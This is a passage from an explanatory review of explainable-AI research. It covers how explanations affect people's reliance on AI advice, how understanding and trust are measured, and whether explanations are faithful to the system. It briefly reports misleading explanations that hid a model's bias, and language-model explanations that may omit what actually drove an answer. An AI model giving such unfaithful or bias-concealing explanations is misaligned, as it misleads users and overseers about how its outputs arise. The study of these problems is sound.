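Experiments from 2026 have not overturned these findings. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down by type of data. But they did not help people recognise bad advice. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .515).

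The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice. As in the worked example, getting people to follow all of a system's advice more often can raise their overall score if the system is right often enough. A gain of two to four points is therefore weak evidence that people got better at judging the advice.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares how much people said they relied on the system with how often they followed its advice. People who reported relying on it more followed its advice more often (a correlation of .425), but their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Those who used the system's explanations in their decisions tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance.

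Looking at the evidence may make people warier, or they may look at it because they are already wary. Either way, a company that judged its assistant by how much users say they rely on it would prefer users who read its explanations to those who looked at the evidence.

### Does the kind of question matter for reliance?

Most of these experiments compare an explanation with no explanation, so they can't show whether a "why" answer leads to better reliance than a "what if" answer. A few studies compare different kinds of explanation. Wang and Yin (2021) tested four, according to Schemmer and colleagues' summary. Showing which inputs mattered in the case at hand made reliance more appropriate, but showing which inputs mattered in general, giving examples and giving counterfactuals had no effect.

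Showing which inputs mattered in a case roughly answers "why?", and a counterfactual can answer "how to?", so this is some evidence for why answers. It is not strong evidence, because the same kind of explanation made reliance less appropriate in two other studies on Schemmer and colleagues' list.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios to compare feature-based explanations with explanations that include examples. People who saw examples adopted more correct advice than people who saw only features, by between 0.3% and 32.9%. But when the advice was wrong, they kept fewer of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. Examples seem to have made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right, though the ranges are so wide that either effect could be large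 or negligible.

In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise study, people accepted wrong recommendations as often with contrastive explanations as with one-sided ones, but the foils had little chance to help under that design. The symptom-checker experiment included a counterfactual but measured trust, not reliance.

None of these studies compares how "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to" answers affect reliance. A direct test would have people answer alone, see advice that is sometimes wrong, receive the answer to one of the four questions and then decide again. "What if" answers might do better here than they did in tests of understanding, because users can change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's name on a loan form, and see whether the output changes. But users would have to think of trying this, and "why" answers require much less of them.

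## How well can the quality of an answer be measured?

In 2009, "why" answers got the lowest usefulness ratings in Lim and Dey's scenario experiment, but people learned the most from them in the decision-tree experiment. Whether an answer counts as good therefore depends on how researchers measure it. The table compares seven common measures, using Maria's fitness band as an example. The band checks her heart rate, pace and temperature before it shows "exercising" or "not exercising".

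| Measure | Example | What it captures | How to score well without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an output | Your heart rate is 120, your pace is 0 and your temperature is 38 °C. What will the band show? | Whether she can apply what she knows to a new case | Give the most common answer, or use common sense |
| Supplying a missing input | Your heart rate is 120, your pace is 0 and the band shows "exercising". What is your temperature? | Whether she can reason back from an output to its conditions | Guess that "exercising" goes with high readings |
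| Stating the rule | When does the band show "exercising"? | Whether she can put what she knows into words | Repeat phrases from the explanation |
| Self-rated understanding | How well do you understand the band? | Her impression of her own knowledge | Be overconfident |
| Satisfaction | Was the explanation complete and useful? | How far the explanation met her wishes | Enjoy a clear explanation that is false |
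| Trust questionnaire | Can you depend on the band? | Her attitude to the band | Like the brand, or never notice a mistake |
| A real decision | Have you exercised enough today? | Whether she decides well with the band's help | Accept everything an accurate band shows, or know a lot about exercise |

### What a test score means

Suppose a system's output is "a" in 80% of the test cases. Someone who always answers "a" scores 80% without knowing anything about the system. On a test with equal numbers of "a" and "b", the same person scores 50%. If researchers can't change the cases, they can calculate accuracy separately for each output and average the two figures. Always answering "a" then gives (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%.

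People who have learned only part of the rule can still score well on a balanced test. To identify them, researchers have to include enough cases in which a likely wrong rule and the true rule give different outputs. Asking for a missing input is also a poor test when any value would be correct. For example, if Maria's heart rate is 80, the band shows "not exercising" at every temperature.

Scoring a rule that someone has put into words takes more work. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, suggest breaking an expert's explanation into small statements and counting how many appear in the user's account. Their example explanation, of a car's cruise control, contains six such statements, including that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. The count gives an idea of how complete the user's knowledge is, but a user could memorize all six statements and still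 be unable to predict what the car will do on a hill.

People can use a system well but explain it badly. Hoffman and colleagues cite research by Berry and Broadbent in which people successfully controlled a simulated industrial process with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. In another study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test, and asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it, because the reasons help to distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses.

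Comparing results across studies is harder still because the terminology is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 user studies, note that researchers often use "explainability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably. A claim that explanations improved understanding may rest on a prediction test or on a single question about how people felt.

### Predicting a system and deciding with its help

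People seldom use a system in order to predict its output, so a prediction test is a proxy task, a stand-in for the work the system is supposed to help with. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from a proxy task carry over to real decisions. (Buçinca later led the exercise study with predicted foils.)

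Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. The explanation was four similar plates for half of the photographs and a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised for the other half. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 65 people saw its recommendation and explanation and then judged the meal themselves.

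| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the similar plates, while people who judged the meals preferred the ingredients. But the people judging meals caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when shown the ingredients (p = .01). A designer who relied on preference or trust in the realistic task would therefore have chosen the worse explanation for catching mistakes. Prediction scores would not have helped, because they were similar for both explanations.

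Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People can't predict the AI without studying its explanations, and those who had to predict it found the ingredients more demanding. People who judge a meal can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. They may even think an AI is more competent if its explanation is more complicated.

The two experiments differed in more than the task. The people who made predictions already knew each meal's fat content, and they earned $2 rather than $5. But the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

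The scores should also be compared with a baseline. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, people who knew the fat content could have predicted about 75% of its decisions by always giving the true answer, but they averaged 64%. In the realistic task, people with explanations judged 74% of the meals correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations and 46% for those without the AI. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 75%.

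The researchers also watched 11 people do the realistic task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention to them. The Laksa participants and the art historians also thought aloud, so they may have examined explanations more carefully than they would have at home.

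### When people overrate their understanding

People often believe they know how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil first demonstrated it in 2002 with everyday devices and natural phenomena. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) found the same illusion among people who used explanations of a model that predicts whether borrowers will miss a loan payment.

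Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with colours showing which features had raised or lowered each predicted risk. They could also call up other requests, or invent one, and see the prediction. Researchers guided 40 people through the study by video call, and another 107 did it online by themselves. Everyone rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that they understood the relative importance of the features.

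| When they rated their understanding | Online | With a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On a test of eight questions, taken after people had explored the explanations, the online group got an average of 2.66 right and the other group 2.85. Guessing would give about 1.9, since six questions had five options and two had three (6/5 + 2/3). By the end, 72% of the online group and 63% of the other group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The study would have looked like a success if it had ended before the test.

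Taking the test did not lower people's ratings of their own understanding until they saw the results. Writing down how the model worked lowered these ratings significantly only when a researcher was present. Those participants spent 10.9 minutes on the task, compared with 6.7 minutes for participants online. Asking people to explain a system to themselves may therefore correct their overconfidence only if they make an effort.

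The final ratings don't measure understanding alone either, since people gave them just after learning their scores on a hard test. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even if they got five questions right. Chromik and colleagues also had no group that took the test without explanations, so the study can't show how much people learned from the explanations.

Participants had difficulty partly because each explanation covered only one prediction. They understood why the model rated a particular borrower as risky but struggled to judge how typical that borrower was. One participant decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that gender had also affected the prediction. Most "why" answers also explain a single output, so they can lead to the same mistake.

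### What the questionnaires measure

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system, which is close to self-rated understanding. On their satisfaction scale, one of the field's standard questionnaires, people rate statements about an explanation, including that it is satisfying, has sufficient detail, seems complete, is useful to their goals and lets them judge when to trust the system. If a study finds that satisfaction correlates with self-rated understanding or trust, this may be partly because the measures cover the same opinion.

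To check whether the statements suited their purpose, the researchers asked 35 people at a meeting on explainable AI to rate each one as essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, that many raters found confusing. Agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged .43 among people with doctorates and .60 among computer scientists. Hoffman and colleagues cite a threshold of .50, but they counted "useful" as well as "essential" in a statement's favour, which made agreement easier to reach. Most of the raters were researchers or computer scientists rather than the users whose satisfaction the statements are meant to measure.

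The scale's reliability was good, with a Cronbach's alpha of .86. This statistic is high when people's answers to the different statements rise and fall together:

alpha = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of statements. A high alpha means the statements measure something consistently, but not that they measure the right thing. Eight statements about how friendly an app seems could have an alpha of .86 without measuring anything about its explanations.

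Hoffman and colleagues then asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not quite significant (p < .08). The reported F statistic, .455, is far too small for that p-value, but 4.55 would fit. The volunteers apparently used a different version of the scale, since the current one has eight statements with five-point answers and a maximum score of 40.

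Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but a test with eight people is too small to support that conclusion. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as false statements, so a volunteer could rate them low without noticing the false statements. A harder and more useful test would compare a true explanation with a false one that is just as well written.

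For trust, they selected questions from existing scales, mostly one by Cahour and Forzy. They report that scales of trust in automation can be reliable, but object that researchers measure trust once, at the end, as if it were fixed. A user may reasonably trust a system for one task and distrust it for another. They advise asking users repeatedly, for instance after individual recommendations, to see whether trust is moving in the right direction. They returned to these measures in a journal article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023).

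*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the eight-statement satisfaction scale and a separate German questionnaire on trust and distrust. Reliability (alpha) was adequate but not high, at .73 for trust and .68 for distrust, and a technical error had removed one of the trust statements. The two scores correlated at −.6, but unreliable scores weaken a correlation. Dividing −.6 by the square root of .729 × .684 gives an estimated correlation of −.85 for perfectly reliable scores, which is much closer to the −1 expected if trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single attitude. These figures don't measure whether people who score high on trust rely on a system more wisely.

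### What to hold equal when comparing questions

In the 2009 decision-tree experiment, "why not" answers may have done worse because of their content, their wording or because participants had not really expected a different result. Differences in length, number of examples, effort and prior knowledge can also distort a comparison.

Some of these differences are easy to remove. If researchers assign people to groups at random, prior knowledge should be about the same in each group, and they can check this with a test beforehand. The number of examples needs more care because a "what if" answer is itself an example. Someone who sees 24 cases with a "what if" answer to each has seen 48 inputs with their outputs, so a fair comparison group needs 24 extra cases.

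Effort is harder to equalise. A "why" answer takes seconds to read, but a "what if" answer requires the user to think of a question, enter the conditions and interpret the result. If everyone has the same short time limit, the "what if" group can hardly use its tool, but without a limit, that group may learn more simply because it spent longer.

Matching "why" and "why not" answers in both wording and information can make them identical. On the exercise bike, Maria's "why not" answer, once reworded without the negative, was one part of her "why" answer. If a researcher then added her temperature and heart rate to match the information, both groups would read the same sentence.

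Winikoff's coffee agent has the same problem. When the question names a colleague's card as the foil, the answer goes from six reasons to two. Adding the other four to match the full answer's length would turn the contrastive answer into the full one. A researcher could instead cut the full answer to two reasons, but keeping the same two would make the answers identical, and keeping any other pair would make their information different.

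The abstract inputs used in 2009 removed everyone's expectations, but this doesn't make the comparison fair either, because people who expect nothing in particular have no reason to ask "why not?"

Researchers need two different comparisons, because the result of one can't settle the other. To help a designer choose between kinds of answer, they should compare each answer in its usual form and accept that a short "why not" answer is useful partly because it is short. To find out whether the question itself matters, they should give everyone the same text and change only the question above it.

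### How a study shapes its count of questions

Counts of users' questions have similar weaknesses. The prompt can make some questions impossible to record. Hoffman and colleagues offer a checklist for people who have just asked a system for an explanation. Its six reasons include wanting to know why the AI did not make some other decision and what it would have done if something had been different, but none is about how to get another result. A company that used the checklist would find no demand for "how to" answers, even if many of its users wanted them.

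The choice of scenarios can change the totals even if people behave in exactly the same way. Suppose "why" and "why not" questions make up 40% of what people ask after a surprise and 10% of what they ask otherwise. If a tenth of the questions follow a surprise, the overall share is:

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%

If half of them do, the share is 25%. An overall percentage therefore depends on the mix of scenarios as well as on the users, so separate figures for surprising and ordinary events would be more useful.

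Researchers also have to decide whether to classify questions by their wording or by the information the person wants. In the household robot study, the share of "why" questions could more than double depending on this choice.

Agreement between two people who classify the same questions doesn't show that they chose the better scheme. It can also be high by chance. If both put 90% of the questions under "fact" at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

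kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 85% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa would be only (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about .17. The 85% is misleading in the same way as an 80% score on a test where 80% of the answers are "a", which someone could get by answering "a" every time.

### Is the answer true of the system?

People can like an explanation, remember it and pass a test on it even if it is wrong about what produced the output. A prediction test exposes a false explanation only if the explanation leads people to make wrong predictions. Questionnaires may be even worse at exposing false explanations. Buçinca and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

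An answer is easiest to verify when a program takes it directly from the rules that produced the output, as with the fitness band's decision tree. The coffee agent's answers also come from a tree, but when several options are available, the program assumes that the agent prefers the one it chose. If the agent had picked a card at random, "I preferred my own card" would be false, although the other reasons would be true. Winikoff notes that designers can make reasons about preferences more precise by adding the agent's values to the tree.

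Most prediction models can't be reduced to a short rule, so researchers use approximations to explain them. Chromik and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. In their data, 32% of loan requests ended in default, and having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from that baseline. The baseline and the contributions always add up to the prediction, but the contributions can hide how inputs interact.

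Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for everyone except people who have both a new job and a large debt, for whom it predicts 70%. The method divides the extra 40 points between the two facts by adding them in each possible order and averaging their effects. The first fact added has no effect and the second raises the prediction by 40 points, so each gets an average of 20. A borrower with both might conclude that paying off her debt would lower her predicted risk by 20 points, when it would lower it by 40.

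A chat assistant's explanation of its answer is harder to verify because the language model generates both as likely text, without looking up a record of its own computation. Asking for reasons in the same message as the question may improve the answer, but the reasons are still generated in this way.

In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, ChatGPT wrote the justifications on request for answers attributed to an invented assistant, Theta. The justifications therefore could not report how Theta had reached its answers, and participants could judge only how good each argument was, not whether it was faithful.

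Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something that shouldn't matter. Suppose an assistant chooses between two train tickets, one of them labeled popular. The researcher moves the label to the other ticket and repeats the request many times. If the choice usually follows the label but the explanations mention only price and travel time, the explanations omit something that affected the choice. Passing this test doesn't show that a model's explanations are faithful in general, because they could still omit other influences.

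It is safer to have other software compute the explanation and use the language model only to put it into words, as Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 chat does. Errors from the two steps can still add up. In that chat, about 91% of the replies matched what the software returned. If the software were right about the prediction model 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, about 82% of the replies would be true of the prediction model (0.91 × 0.90).

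### A study that would avoid these faults

To find out what people ask, researchers could give several hundred people a working system for a few weeks, such as a phone that filters messages. Participants could type questions about anything the system did, but they would not be given suggested questions or required to ask any. The software would record what had happened before each question and how often people asked nothing. Two researchers would classify every question by its wording and by the information needed to answer it, and check unclear ones with the person who asked. Participants would not see a list of question types until the end of the study, when they would rate the importance of each type.

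A separate experiment would test how the answers affect understanding and trust. It would need a system with known rules, so that a program could derive faithful answers, and at least three possible outputs, so that naming a foil would make a difference. The setting could be familiar, but participants would first take a test of what they already believed about it. They would then predict each output before seeing it, and any wrong prediction would serve as the foil.

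The researchers would randomly assign people to six groups. Four would get "why", "why not", "what if" or "how to" answers in their usual form, one would get empty explanations, and one would get extra examples instead. Two further groups would read identical text, one under the question "why?" and the other under "why not?"

All participants would take tests without explanations on the same day and again a week later. They would predict outputs on a balanced test, supply missing inputs, state the rule and find a change that produced a chosen result. They would also make decisions with advice that was sometimes wrong, giving their own answer first so that the researchers could calculate appropriate reliance. They would rate their understanding and trust before the tests, after them and again after seeing their results.

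The groups would have to be larger than in most of these studies. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual .05 level, each needs about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² / difference²

Detecting a gap of six points, about the size of the one between "why" and "why not" in 2009, takes 98 people per group if scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. That is about three times as many as in the 2009 experiment. The researchers would also have to choose their main measure in advance, because seven measures and five comparisons would mean 35 tests, and one or two would probably be significant even if the answers made no difference.

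Two final groups would test the questionnaires. One group would read true explanations, and the other would read false explanations of the same length and style that cited an input the system had not used. If both groups were equally satisfied, satisfaction scores could not be evidence that an explanation was true.

If "why not" answers did better only after wrong predictions, the likely reason would be the user's expectation. If the two kinds of answer performed differently in their usual form, but identical text worked equally well under both questions, the cause would more likely be their content or length. Researchers could learn less about chat assistants from the experiment, because nobody has a short set of rules from which to derive a language model's true reasons. They would first have to run tests like the one with the train tickets, and use only explanations that passed.
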